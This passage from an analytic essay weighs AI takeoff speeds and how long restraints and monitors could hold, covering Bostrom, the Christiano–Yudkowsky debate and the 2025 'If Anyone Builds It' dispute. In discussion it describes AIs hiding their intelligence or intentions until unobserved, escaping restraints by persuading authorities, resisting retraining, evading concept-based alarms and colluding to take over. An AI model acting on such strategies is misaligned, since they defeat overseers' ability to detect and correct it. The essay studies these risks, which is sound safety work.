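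His other example starts before crossover, when people do nearly all the work. He supposed that a constant effort *c* doubles the system's capability every 18 months, roughly the historical pace of computer hardware and software together. Constant effort can produce steady doubling only if the system becomes easier to improve as it gets better, so he set *R* = 1/*I*. At crossover the AI's own effort equals *c*, and from then on

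d*I*/d*t* = (*c* + *I*) × *I*

The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and each one after that is shorter. Eighteen months after crossover, the equation gives an infinite result. A real system would hit physical limits, so the equation must fail before then. But by the time it fails, the AI could be a thousand times as capable as it was at crossover.

The table shows how many months after crossover an AI reaches various levels. The left-hand case uses the 18-month doubling time for comparison.

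| Capability relative to crossover | Constant recalcitrance | Falling recalcitrance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 18 | 7.5 |
| 4 times | 36 | 12.2 |
| 8 times | 54 | 14.9 |
| 16 times | 72 | 16.4 |
| 1,000 times | 179 | just under 18 |

If the AI first needs restraining at crossover and a restraint holds until the AI is eight times as capable, the restraint stays useful for four and a half years in the exponential case and 15 months in the other. A restraint twice as strong lasts 18 months longer in the first case but only a month and a half longer in the second.

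In the second case, overseers would do better to limit the AI's work on itself than to strengthen its containment. If they stopped that work entirely at crossover, people's efforts would keep doubling its capability every 18 months, and the same restraint would last 54 months. Halving the AI's contribution would move the point where the equation gives infinite capability from 18 months to 28.5. Stopping all human work and leaving the AI to continue alone would move it only to 26. These results depend on Bostrom's illustrative assumption about recalcitrance and on overseers being able to enforce the limit. But he expected optimization power to rise "in the absence of" deliberate measures to prevent it, which leaves room for such a limit.

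### Why Bostrom expected a fast or moderate takeoff

Bostrom acknowledged that nothing like a fast or moderate takeoff had ever happened. The nearest parallels, the agricultural and industrial revolutions, took from decades to millennia. He still thought a slow takeoff was unlikely, because he expected that at around the human level AI would become easier to improve and more effort would go into improving it.

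One possible reason was that programmers might take a long time to find a single key idea, and their AI might then go from well below human level to well above it. A sudden rise could also be partly an illusion. A village idiot and Einstein are close together on a scale that includes mice and chimpanzees, though people think of them as far apart, so an AI that had seemed stupid for years might pass both within a month.

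Bostrom also thought that useful material might already be available to the AI. He imagined a system that could read as well as a ten-year-old but at a computer's speed, and so could master everything in the Library of Congress within weeks. Extra hardware might be just as easy to get. If the first human-level AI ran on a personal computer, its owners could run it on thousands of times as much computing power for a million dollars.

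Effort would increase too, even before crossover, as success attracted researchers and money.

In the discussion of *Superintelligence 6*, one commenter asked why an AI that reads so quickly would not have read most of the internet before reaching human level. If cheap hardware helped, the commenter added, its developers would presumably have been using plenty of that too. Another commenter answered that weaker systems might be unable to read at all, so written material would suddenly become useful once an AI could read. Language models mostly support the first commenter's objection, since their developers trained them on a large part of the internet, in huge data centres, while they were still far below human level at most work. Bostrom had allowed for the point about hardware, writing that the first human-level AI might come from a large project with expensive supercomputers that nobody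 could cheaply multiply. This was one of his reasons for not ruling out a slow takeoff.

His argument that effort would rise has held up better, but it doesn't establish how long a takeoff would last. Growing investment could produce a takeoff of ten months or ten years, depending on how quickly the remaining problems get harder.

The length of the takeoff also affects who could restrain the leading project. In the past technology races Bostrom examined, the leader was typically a few months to a few years ahead of its nearest rival. A takeoff that lasted weeks would almost certainly be over before the runner-up's began, so no rival would be strong enough to check the leader. He noted that governments could still nationalise a project or shut it down beforehand, since intelligence agencies that took the possibility of a takeoff seriously would probably be watching the most promising projects.

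### What "temporary" is worth

Bostrom divided the ways of controlling an AI into capability control, which limits what it can do, and motivation selection, which shapes its goals. Capability control includes confinement, incentives to cooperate, deliberate limits on the AI's abilities or information, and tripwires. He judged capability control to be a temporary aid at best. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a reconstruction of the book's argument from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, gives the weakness of capability control as the reason people have to design a superintelligence's values.

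The philosopher John Danaher explained in a 2014 article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that people must have one of the two kinds of control in place before an AI becomes superintelligent, because afterwards it could have a decisive advantage over them. Bostrom thought people would probably get only one chance, since an unfriendly superintelligence would stop them from replacing it or changing its preferences. So for him, the value of a temporary restraint depends on how much work on the AI's motives people finish while it holds. An extra year would help researchers who are six months from a solution far more than researchers who are thirty years away.

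Sotala and Yampolskiy were a little more hopeful, because they thought a confined AI might help with the work. External constraints might let people develop more intelligent AIs safely, so the time when an AI was restrained might be more productive than the time before. Karnofsky reasoned similarly. He imagined a specialised "philosopher AI" that could do in a short time what the institute had spent years on. If he was right, a year of restraint late in the process with such tools could be worth more than a decade of theory starting in 2011. Tallinn saw at least a 10 percent chance of AGI within 20 years and didn't want to count on those tools arriving first.

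A slow takeoff would make the temporary period longer but not permanent. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014), Brian Tomasik argued that a soft takeoff was more likely, with many sectors of society adapting to AI in small steps. He still expected that people would eventually be unable to keep up with the pace of AI thinking and would have to hand over power to AIs they trusted, uploaded human minds, or some combination of the two.

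How much the extra time can achieve depends on whether developers can make an existing system safe. Karnofsky and Amodei discussed this in October 2013 with Yudkowsky, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, and Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI. In Open Philanthropy's transcript, *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Steinhardt says that the more safety research people have done, the later in development they can apply it. Yudkowsky thought it too optimistic to expect a technique that could turn an arbitrary powerful AI into a friendly one. He also doubted that tests on weaker systems would settle the matter, because becoming superintelligent would change conditions that nobody had been able to vary before.

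If Steinhardt was right, developers with a restrained but unsafe AI could use a five-year window to make it safe, whereas in Yudkowsky's view they would probably have to use those years to build a different AI while preventing anyone from releasing the first.

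## Christiano's case for a slow takeoff, 2018, and Yudkowsky's reply, 2021

Steinhardt and Yudkowsky disagreed about how much developers could learn from AIs weaker than a superintelligence. Developers can learn from such AIs only if they have them for long enough. In February 2018 Paul Christiano, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, argued that people would probably have them for years, and that these AIs would be changing the world before a superintelligence existed. Yudkowsky replied in September 2021, and that November he and Christiano put numbers on one of their disagreements.

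### Doubling in four years before doubling in one

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) defined a slow takeoff as one with a complete four-year doubling of world output before the first one-year doubling. Doubling in four years requires average growth of about 19 percent a year, while the world economy normally grows 3 or 4 percent. So if Christiano was right, people would live through several years of extraordinary growth before output first doubled in a single year.

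Christiano stressed that a slow takeoff in this sense brings bigger changes sooner, because AI transforms the economy before superintelligence exists. Yudkowsky thought this was misleading, because people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect superintelligence to arrive later, so the big changes they predict are also further from today.

A comment on the LessWrong post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes a simple economy that only just meets the definition of a slow takeoff. AIs can do any work that people do, so total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The table shows how total output grows with human output fixed at 100.

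| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth since the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| −3 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2.4% |
| −2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7.1% |
| −1 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 0 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 1 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

The economy first doubles in a single year between year 0 and year 1. In the four years before that, it grows from 101.2 to 200, and a little ordinary growth in human output would complete the doubling, so this takeoff is slow. But two years before the one-year doubling starts, growth is only 7 percent, which a government could mistake for a good recovery from a recession. If AI output quadrupled every year instead of tripling, the economy would grow by only about half in the four years before its first one-year doubling, and the takeoff would be fast. Two quite similar scenarios therefore get different labels, and in both of them overseers who waited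 for the economic statistics would have little time.

### Why a weaker AI should come first

Christiano's main argument is that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, because a worse version of something is usually easier to build. The slightly worse AI, he argues, would also transform the world, with growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great.

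He also made the argument in terms of money. Suppose a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been worth spending half as much on an AI that could merely transform the world, because it would have earned six months of absurd profits. Similarly, anyone seeking a decisive military advantage will probably find that a rival has already gained a fairly large one for less money.

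Christiano thought this reasoning had a good historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. But the blogger Scott Alexander reports in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

It is easy to accept that a weaker AI comes first, but harder to show that it would have nearly the same effect. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the example of half a word processor, which comes before a whole one but can't be used to write a letter. The review, by a small research group, came out the day before Christiano's essay and covers many of the same arguments.

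### The arguments for a jump

AI Impacts defined a discontinuity as an advance that pushes a measure of progress well above its past trend, and measured its size in years of progress at the previous rate. In 2007, for instance, chess programs made slightly more than five years of progress at once. Jumps of more than about ten years seemed rare, so AI Impacts considered whether there was any special reason to expect one near human-level AI.

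Christiano thought the best argument for a fast takeoff was the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Their brains are similar, but only humans build power stations. If the last AI before AGI is like a chimpanzee, it will be of little use to anyone, and the next one could transform the world. Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technology or science, and that human skill at these was nearly a fluke, whereas AI developers will be selecting for usefulness all along. Alexander compares evolution to a company that improves its products for years but forgets to set up a sales department. When it opens one, sales leap from almost nothing to millions, but a company that cared about profit would have opened one at the start.

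*Continuing the takeoffs debate* splits this answer into two claims. The first is that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had selected for culture all along. The second is that people will keep selecting for whatever makes AIs more capable. Developers can do this only if they know what to select for, or if it raises the scores they are already trying to improve. AI Impacts added that humans may owe much of their success to sharing inventions through language rather than to vastly better individual brains.

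Even if the analogy holds, it is hard to convert into a length of time. Alexander tries by scaling the 500 million years since the Cambrian period to the history of AI since 1955, which makes the seven million years between chimpanzees and humans equivalent to about one year of AI research. He calls the comparison very forced and says Christiano convinced him not to give the chimpanzee analogy much weight.

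A jump could also come from finding a single missing insight that an AI needs to be generally intelligent. Christiano replied that such cases are uncommon in the history of technology, and that AI in particular has depended relatively little on key insights. AI Impacts pointed out that few of the many simple things people have invented caused a large discontinuity.

A related idea is that AIs cross a threshold of universality, beyond which a system given enough time could teach itself anything. Christiano thought AIs would cross it early. If universality is very useful, he reasoned, designers will accept a slow and expensive system to get it, so the first universal AIs will be weak. He suspected that people could already build one but hadn't bothered because it would be so slow.

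Christiano expected AI that is mediocre at recursive self-improvement to come before AI that is great at it. AI Impacts noted that feedback loops are common but very rarely run fast enough for long enough to dominate everything else. Expecting this loop to be an exception therefore requires a further reason, such as measurements showing unusually strong feedback. AI Impacts found no such reason persuasive, but concluded that the question was open.

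Two years later, Grace (2020) reported on 37 technological trends in *Discontinuous progress in history* and found ten events that had clearly pushed a trend forward by more than a century's worth of progress at once. One was the development of nuclear weapons. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half to twice the strength of TNT by weight, and in 1945 nuclear weapons raised that to about 4,500 times.

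Grace's account of the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic is more useful to overseers, because it explains how steady progress can produce a jump. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but this made no difference to Atlantic crossings until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. When two pilots managed it in 1919, sixteen years of gradual improvement raised the record speed for a crossing all at once, to about four times that of the best ocean liner.

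AI could become dangerous in a similar way. A system might get better at planning for years but be unable to act on its plans because it couldn't get past ordinary computer security. Once it could, all its planning skill would become dangerous at once. Grace observed that some of these jumps were predictable. Someone who saw that rockets were gaining speed faster than aeroplanes could have forecast a leap when rockets became able to reach another continent. Overseers could try to forecast jumps in AI the same way, provided they measure each ability an escape requires and not just whether the system can escape.

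### Many services instead of one agent

Most of these arguments are about a single AI that crosses some line. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology and then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questioned that picture in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He proposed thinking of AI as a growing collection of services that each do a bounded task. Machine translation is his example of a service that could become superhuman and stay safe. Developing new services is itself a task that AI could increasingly take over. The collection could then do anything a superintelligence could, although no part of it would be an agent with broad goals of its own.

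Drexler's argument does not depend on a slow takeoff. He expected automated research to greatly speed up AI development, perhaps to the point of an intelligence explosion, but across many tools rather than inside one mind. He thought people could guide and monitor basic research from outside the main loop, without approving every step, and keep their closest attention for systems that act in the world. AI could help them criticise and monitor other AI. He also thought overseers could easily prevent several superintelligent question-answering systems from colluding, and so use them to check one another.

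He argued that services would make a dangerous agent easier to control, though they wouldn't guarantee control. They could also help someone build such an agent, or help criminals directly. But by the time anyone built a dangerous agent, the world would already have superintelligent tools to defend itself with.

Drexler also argued that general-purpose agents offer no compelling value over services, but commercial practice has gone against him. Developers have trained single models for a very wide range of tasks and then, as with Tallinn's oracle, connected them to tools that let them act.

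### What follows for restraints

*Takeoff speeds* is about growth, so any conclusions about restraints are inferences from it. If Christiano is right, by the time an AI needs strong restraints, its overseers will have other AIs that are only slightly weaker. They could use these to read the new system's outputs and look for holes in its confinement. Rival companies and governments would have similar AIs, so no project would be far ahead of all the others. Developers would also have seen slightly weaker systems go wrong while they could still switch them off and correct the fault.

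This reasoning starts with Christiano's claim that weaker AIs come first and are nearly as strong, economically and militarily, as the ones that follow. Alexander explains that in a slow takeoff people would have time to test AIs slightly below human level and get governments involved, and would not have to get every detail right in advance. Drexler makes the claim about AI-assisted monitoring, and Barnett drew the conclusion about restraints in his 2019 post on continuous takeoff.

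The reader must also assume that the weaker AIs would be good at guarding stronger ones, not just at earning money, and that their goals would lead them to do it. If one developer trained both by the same method, both may have the same faulty goals. The reader must further assume that weak systems fail in ways that resemble the failures of strong ones, and that people who see a failure will act on it even if their competitors don't.

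Even if a weaker AI comes first, overseers also need time to turn it into a monitor they trust. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this takes six months and that a monitor can restrain an AI up to eight times as capable as itself. If capability doubles every year, the newest AI is always about 1.4 times as capable as the newest monitor, so the restraint never fails. If capability doubles every month, the newest AI is 64 times as capable, and the monitor is already useless when it is ready.

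Christiano didn't think a slow takeoff would make AI safe. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he estimated that failures to give AI the right goals would reduce humanity's potential by 10 to 20 percent, averaged over futures where people succeed and futures where they fail.

### A history that looks smooth afterwards

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about the essay in an online chat on 14 September 2021. Yudkowsky agreed that something slightly weaker nearly always comes first, but thought this helped people very little. An almost critical nuclear pile existed just one hour before the first critical one. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but none that flew 80 percent more slowly. Whatever happens with AI, he wrote, people will be able to look back and find earlier systems that foreshadowed the final one, though they may still have had no usable warning.

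Yudkowsky objected mainly to the idea that 95 percent of the technology should produce at least 10 percent of the effect. No cryptocurrency appeared a year before Bitcoin with 95 percent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. Chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of what a human brain has, but they have not made a tenth of the progress humans have made toward reaching the Moon.

Christiano had already answered the point about chimpanzees, but Yudkowsky thought the answer missed what the comparison shows. Natural selection trained our ancestors on chipping stone handaxes and outwitting one another, and with a fairly small number of new genes it produced a brain that could also design a nuclear power station. So a small change in design can make a mind enormously more general, whatever the process that found it was selecting for. AI developers might come across such a change too. This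 is a strong reply to the claim that a jump is impossible, but weaker evidence that one is likely, since thousands of researchers are now looking for this kind of generality and would probably use an early, weak form of it.

Yudkowsky's most damaging point for restraints was that an AI's behaviour can change suddenly even if its abilities grow smoothly. He argued that before there is an AI that can hide its actions completely from its programmers, there will be one that can hide 95 percent of their meaning, perhaps only two hours earlier. The weaker AI will do nothing wrong because it doesn't want to get caught, but that will change once it becomes confident that nobody will notice. An even weaker system might understand only that certain actions get it into trouble and avoid those, and Yudkowsky expected its operators to be pleased with it.

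If he is right, failures do not show up while people can still correct them, and overseers lose one of the two benefits that a slow takeoff seemed to offer. They keep part of the other, because a monitor restrains an AI for as long as the AI thinks it might be caught. That restraint would achieve nothing in a two-hour takeoff, but in one where the 95 percent stage lasts two years, it would be valuable throughout. However, overseers could not tell from the AI's good behaviour how much longer the restraint would last.

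Yudkowsky also doubted that people would respond to the failures they did see. Christiano had written that incredibly powerful AI would emerge into a world where everyone was probably already "freaking out". Yudkowsky pointed to Covid-19, when regulators moved slowly and rich countries did little to build more vaccine factories, even though the waves were fairly predictable. He expected that if one AI developer got scared and stopped, another would carry on.

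Christiano's replies were mostly about timing. He argued that at some point AI will make people and AI together twice as good at further AI research as people alone. The next doubling might take six months, and the one after that three months. He expected AI to overtake human researchers as soon as it is about as fast as they are, and asked why that should happen only once it can double its ability in ten seconds. He also argued that if a system can foom in a day, an earlier system could have foomed in a month and would have done so first.

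That is a good reason to doubt a foom that starts from nothing, but overseers may still not have much time. Christiano described doubling times that shrink from 12 months to 6 to 3. If they kept halving, a fixed restraint that works for three doublings would last 21 months, as calculated earlier. Monitors that were always six months behind the newest AI, and could restrain a system eight times as capable as themselves, would work for only about two months longer.

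Christiano also said he would expect a hard takeoff if people were unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research and then one day began to. This complicates the lesson of Bostrom's equation, that limiting an AI's work on itself is the best way to lengthen the window. Such a limit gives people more time while it holds, but if its supporters then lose a vote, or one company defects, the AI that starts improving itself is much stronger than the one that would have started years earlier.

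Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about the AI industry. Christiano expected investment to reach trillions of dollars, making it hard for anyone to pull ahead. He thought DeepMind's program AlphaGo had broken the trend in Go because a large laboratory had entered a field of small projects. Yudkowsky replied that Christiano was assuming a world without secrets, in which everyone knows the path to AGI and is already investing in it. He said important inventions often come from a weird prototype outside the mainstream, such as the Wright Flyer. He allowed that AGI might come from an approach many people were already pursuing. So far the strongest systems have come from the most crowded and expensive part of the field, as Christiano expected.

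### Progress that nobody can measure well

Alexander gives an example in which Christiano is right about the technology and Yudkowsky is right about what people notice. An AI's effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year, but researchers can measure it only vaguely and indirectly. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a paper in a third-tier journal about a benchmark improvement. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, everything in society changes. Years later, someone finds the right measure and graphs it, showing that progress was steady all along.

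IQ scores aren't really a quantity that can triple, but the example shows why a smooth curve offers little reassurance. When the new AI reaches an IQ of 200, the best guard available is last year's AI, which has an IQ of 66. The warning had also appeared in the journal, but only readers who knew what it meant could have recognized it.

An AI could distort the measurements by hiding its intelligence. Alexander imagines an AI with an IQ of 200 that doubles every six months. It thinks it would need an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that could destroy humanity. Its best plan is to spend a year appearing less intelligent than it is, so outsiders would see disappointing progress and then a catastrophe.

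He later regretted having called gradual takeoffs slow. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* (2023) discusses Tom Davidson's model, in which AIs take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Significantly superhuman AIs follow within another year.

### Whether output would rise in time

Christiano's definition relies on AI having a visible effect on economic output, and Yudkowsky doubted that it would. He expected that "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead". He argued that people could already design a vaccine in a day and spent the rest of the time getting permission to sell it. An AI that could build houses cheaply would run into the same laws that stop people from building them. Such rules would limit the ordinary uses of AI, and so keep growth normal, but they would not stop an AI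 that was prepared to ignore them.

Christiano replied that factories, solar panels, robots and computer chips leave plenty of room for growth, and that at least one country would probably be willing to build them.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, objected to output as a measure for a different reason. He argued that what matters is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the danger from AI. Growth and the point of no return both result from advances in AI, but they may require different abilities and take different lengths of time. AIs can speed up the whole economy only if they are cheaper than the workers they replace and companies design products and build factories. But a single very clever AI that costs a million dollars a day to run might be enough to become the power behind a political faction.

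An AI might need even less capability to escape its restraints. If a developer's safety method is faulty, the resulting AI would only need to help persuade the authorities that the method works and that its critics are paranoid, which many respected people would probably already be saying. Restraints would then lapse without conflict, while economic output grew at its usual rate.

Kokotajlo offered the European empires as a precedent. Cortés took two years to conquer Mexico, and by 1700 Europeans ruled most of the Americas, although world economic growth didn't really pick up until around 1850. A commenter replied that growth in the conquering countries was already remarkable by then. Britain's population had grown by 0.14 percent a year between 1000 and 1500, fast for the time, and by 0.39 percent a year over the next two centuries. Kokotajlo accepted that this weakened his example. The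 objection suggests that overseers should watch the leading countries or companies rather than the world total. Kokotajlo agreed that the share prices of AI companies would be a better signal than world output, though still not a great one.

He left open whether the point of no return would come before growth took off or years after. So a restraint that people plan to introduce when the economy starts to accelerate may come too late, even in a takeoff that Christiano would call slow.

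### A bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

Christiano complained that Yudkowsky kept saying events had proved him right without having predicted anything beforehand. They spent much of the chat struggling to find something to bet on. Yudkowsky's firmest predictions were about the very end, and he thought regulation might keep AI from earning much before then, so he had no strong expectations about the years leading up to it.

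In November 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky found one forecast they disagreed on, about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school pupils with six very hard problems. Christiano's post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) records that he saw less than an 8 percent chance that an AI built before the contest could win a gold medal in any year from 2022 to 2025, while Yudkowsky saw more than a 16 percent chance. Christiano gave less than 4 percent to an AI solving the hardest problem, which he picked by a fixed rule.

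On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that its AI had reached gold-medal level at the IMO, according to *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*. The prediction market on the question resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result, so Yudkowsky won.

The result gave Yudkowsky only a little credit. He had given an AI winning gold twice the probability that Christiano did, so someone who had trusted them equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much, if this were the only evidence and both had thought hard about the question. Christiano called this one bit of credit. Had no AI won gold, the same calculation would have favoured Christiano by 92 to 84, or about 1.1 to 1. A commenter thought even a factor of two was far too much, since neither man had spent much effort on the question, and Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to change one's view much.

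Christiano had written in advance that losing the bet would be significant evidence that powerful AI was coming sooner, and might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 percent. He also explained that it would be weak evidence about whether progress is continuous, because few people had invested in automated theorem proving, it had little economic importance, and there was almost no trend to extrapolate. His argument was about crowded fields where a lot of money is at stake. Progress at the Olympiad also came in more than one step, since an AI had reached silver-medal standard in July 2024, a result Christiano had said beforehand would not surprise him.

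A bet on growth would have tested the essay more directly. In the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano offered a 25 percent chance of four consecutive years before 2045 with real growth above 10 percent each year, caused by automation. Four years at exactly 10 percent would raise output by 46 percent, well short of the doubling in his definition. He admitted the terms were unsatisfying, because Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 "unless the world ends".

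## The dispute over If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, 2025: does the argument need a fast takeoff?

Yudkowsky's firmest predictions had been about how AI development would end, and in September 2025 he and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published a book on that subject, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that "Humanity only gets one shot at the real test". Engineers usually learn to build difficult things by getting them wrong a few times, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill everyone, leaving nobody to correct the mistake.

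If weaker AIs can't prepare people for that test, then keeping them under control for some years achieves little besides delay. In 2001 Yudkowsky expected hardly any such years. He and Soares spend little time on how quickly AI will develop, as a review on Lawfare noted, so readers had to work out for themselves whether the argument still depends on a fast takeoff.

### Collier's objection and Harms's reply

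Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible* (2025), a review for the magazine *Asterisk*, argued that the book's case does need a fast takeoff. In her view, people get only one chance if today's AIs are so unlike a superintelligence that studying them teaches nothing useful, which might be true after a sudden jump. But if progress is continuous, even if fairly quick, each AI resembles the next, and she concluded that people would have more than one chance. She complained that the book gives fast takeoff two sentences in its introduction and never defends it.

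Collier added that Yudkowsky once expected AI to go from village-idiot level to Einstein level in almost no time, whereas it has spent plenty of time between the two. This counts against his old forecast, but it is weaker evidence about progress above human level, where the danger described in the book lies.

Max Harms, who also works at MIRI, replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025) that the argument works at any takeoff speed. Harms pointed out that Sable, the AI in the book's takeover story, can't improve itself much until people have already lost control. Yudkowsky and Soares chose such an AI to show that their argument didn't need an intelligence explosion. Harms also thought that Collier had misread them as calling current research irrelevant, when their view is that it is insufficient.

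Harms compared the situation to an asteroid spotted late. Engineers' extensive knowledge of spacecraft would help them, but they would still have only one chance to deflect it. So people can have relevant knowledge about a problem and still get only one chance to solve it.

This is a useful distinction, but the asteroid is a poor example of a problem that speed doesn't affect. A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2026 essay about the same argument, *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, noted that with more warning the engineers could watch the first mission fail and send another. The commenter suggested imagining a shield close to the Earth instead. People would find out whether it works only when the asteroid arrives, however early they built it. Harms's argument holds only if superintelligence is like the shield in this respect.

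Harms argued that the "it" in the book's title is a superintelligence that has the wrong goals and can take over the world. If a weaker AI tries and fails, people may learn from the attempt, but they still have no experience of an AI that could succeed.

### What Collier withdrew and what she kept

In the comments on Harms's post, Collier accepted that her wording had been too extreme when she treated foom as essential to the book. She still maintained that the book's argument needs "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first dangerous AI and earlier ones, and she thought the story of Sable showed this. In that story, Sable's makers leave the AI thinking for sixteen hours overnight. It works out how to escape and takes over the world within months.

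Other readers objected that little about Sable is new. Earlier AIs in the story had also thought about how to avoid retraining, and Sable differs from them mainly because its engineers added three plausible technical advances. Collier also got a detail wrong, since the engineers, not Sable, designed the wordless form in which it reasons. But Sable's concepts do drift from human ones during the night, so the company's alarms stop working. The book compares them to alarms that detect thoughts about gods throwing lightning bolts, which may work in both English and Spanish but fail when the speaker starts thinking about electricity and air pressure.

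Speed matters in the story even without an intelligence explosion, because Sable's thinking outgrows the alarms before anyone can update them. If the same drift had taken two years, researchers could have retrained the alarms several times, provided they noticed that Sable's concepts were changing. The book's other explanation for the disaster, competition between companies, would also apply in a slow takeoff. A company with better monitoring might notice the problem and stop, but a competitor with fewer precautions would carry on.

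Collier's remaining objection was mostly about certainty. She agreed that building superintelligence has an unacceptably high chance of killing everyone, but thought people might survive if progress was gradual, a possibility the book's title excludes. Harms conceded that the book doesn't prove that everyone would die.

She also questioned the phrase "able to take over the world", because whether an AI can do that depends on the world as well as the AI. The book's story relies heavily on biotechnology, and the biologists she had asked doubted that an AI could do such work without many slow experiments. She therefore expected a wide range of AIs that outperform human experts but can't seize power on their own. In that range, restraints can still hold, and what happens depends largely on how people use them.

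### The first critical try

Yudkowsky had called the decisive test the "first critical try" in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect disaster. He also wrote there that every difficulty he listed could be solved with 100 years and unlimited retries. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made the idea more precise in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024). ("Alignment" means giving an AI the goals its makers intend.) He placed the first critical try at the point where AIs first become able to kill or disempower everyone if they choose to. From then on, people's safety depends on AIs not wanting to do this, rather than on their being unable to.

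A critical try isn't necessarily dangerous. Drinking from a new bottle of water is a critical try, because someone who drank a deadly poison couldn't learn from the mistake, but the bottle almost certainly contains no poison. People also sometimes get a difficult thing right the first time by practising under conditions that are similar enough and less dangerous, as they did for the Moon landing. Carlsmith thought the real worry was that AI might not allow such practice.

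The AIs able to take over might also be a group. Carlsmith distinguished four cases, which differ in how people might avoid them.

| Who could take over | How people might avoid it |
|---|---|
| One AI without help | Keep the rest of the world strong enough to resist any single AI |
| Several AIs that coordinate | Rely less on AIs as guards, and keep AIs from coordinating |
| Several AIs that each seek power, within a short time | Very hard, since the AIs don't need to communicate |
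| Several AIs that each seek power, over a long time | Regain control after each attempt before the next one |

The last two rows show one way time helps. People may have dealt with one escaped AI if the next one escapes six months later, but probably not if it escapes a few days later. The second row shows a risk of using AIs to guard each other. Carlsmith expected that people would probably need powerful AIs to restrain powerful AIs, and the whole group might then be able to take over together.

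The definition of the first critical try depends on what AIs can do, so restraints affect when it comes. An AI that could overpower a badly defended world might fail against a well-defended one. Harms is right that slow progress doesn't remove the first critical try, but better defences can postpone it, and a slow takeoff gives people longer to build them.

### Correcting flaws in the next release

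A commenter under Harms's post argued that there would be no single "it" to get right. Without foom, AIs would gradually take on more responsibility, and no single release would have to be perfect, because developers could observe its flaws and correct them in the next. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, became openly hostile to some users in 2023, for example, and developers have since made such behaviour very rare. The commenter compared AI to genetically engineered people who get a little more capable with each generation and slowly gain more of the world's wealth and important jobs, without anyone ever building "the superhuman".

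Another commenter replied that the gradualist must accept either that people could contain every failure, however capable AIs became, or that at some point they couldn't. If they couldn't, there would still be a critical try, and the gradualist would have to hope that earlier AIs had prepared people for it.

A third commenter thought that people could lose control without any dramatic release. Another participant had argued against a ban on AI development because more than a tenth of the value of the American stock market now depended on AI. The third commenter doubted that this had been true five years earlier and expected a ban to become even harder. Correcting AI systems after each release protects people only while they are still willing and able to stop releasing new ones.

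Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* describes a plan based on correction. Developers who can't reliably give an AI the right goals might still catch and fix the wrong ones, much as bumpers along the gutters will probably help a first-time bowler hit some pins. The philosopher William MacAskill described the gradualist hope as a series of stages, in which people first align or control an AI slightly below human level, then use it to help with one at human level, and so on. The LessWrong question *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* quotes his review, among others, to show how many reviewers had made much the same objection as Collier.

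MacAskill relied on a distinction that Christiano had made in response to *AGI Ruin*. Christiano agreed that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but disagreed that they can learn nothing about it from experiments and failures beforehand. He complained that Yudkowsky often conflated the two claims.

In *Irretrievability*, Yudkowsky (2026) denied claiming that people could learn nothing. He thought they wouldn't learn enough, and gave examples from space travel and war. NASA could send new software to its Viking 1 lander on Mars, but in 1982 an update meant to protect the battery overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the lander never received another update. A plan to fix an AI in the next release has the same weakness, because it works only while people still control the next release.

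His Mars Observer example shows that slowness alone doesn't help. NASA lost contact with the probe in 1993, just before it was due to enter orbit. Investigators' best guess was that fuel vapours had leaked into its pipes during the eleven-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. If engineers had known about the leak, they would have had months to think about it.

One commenter on the essay saw all these failures as a race between how quickly a system goes off course and how quickly people can correct it. This is similar to the earlier formula in which overseers and AI both improve. It explains why speed matters, but it doesn't settle whether the argument needs a fast takeoff, because people can't correct even a slow drift if they don't see it.

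Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, wrote in the same discussion that the remaining disagreement is quantitative. He expected some risk of irreversible catastrophe at each level of capability, which people could reduce substantially by working with weaker AIs. How much would depend on how long they had, how well they used the time, and how closely the weaker AIs resembled the stronger ones. He thought Yudkowsky's essay hadn't shown the benefit to be small. Historical analogies can't show that, because France's defeat in 1940 isn't evidence of how much people can learn about a language model by studying its predecessor.

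### A flaw that waits

Yudkowsky's best example is more ordinary. Lending someone ten dollars can't show whether they would steal a billion, because a sensible thief would return the ten.

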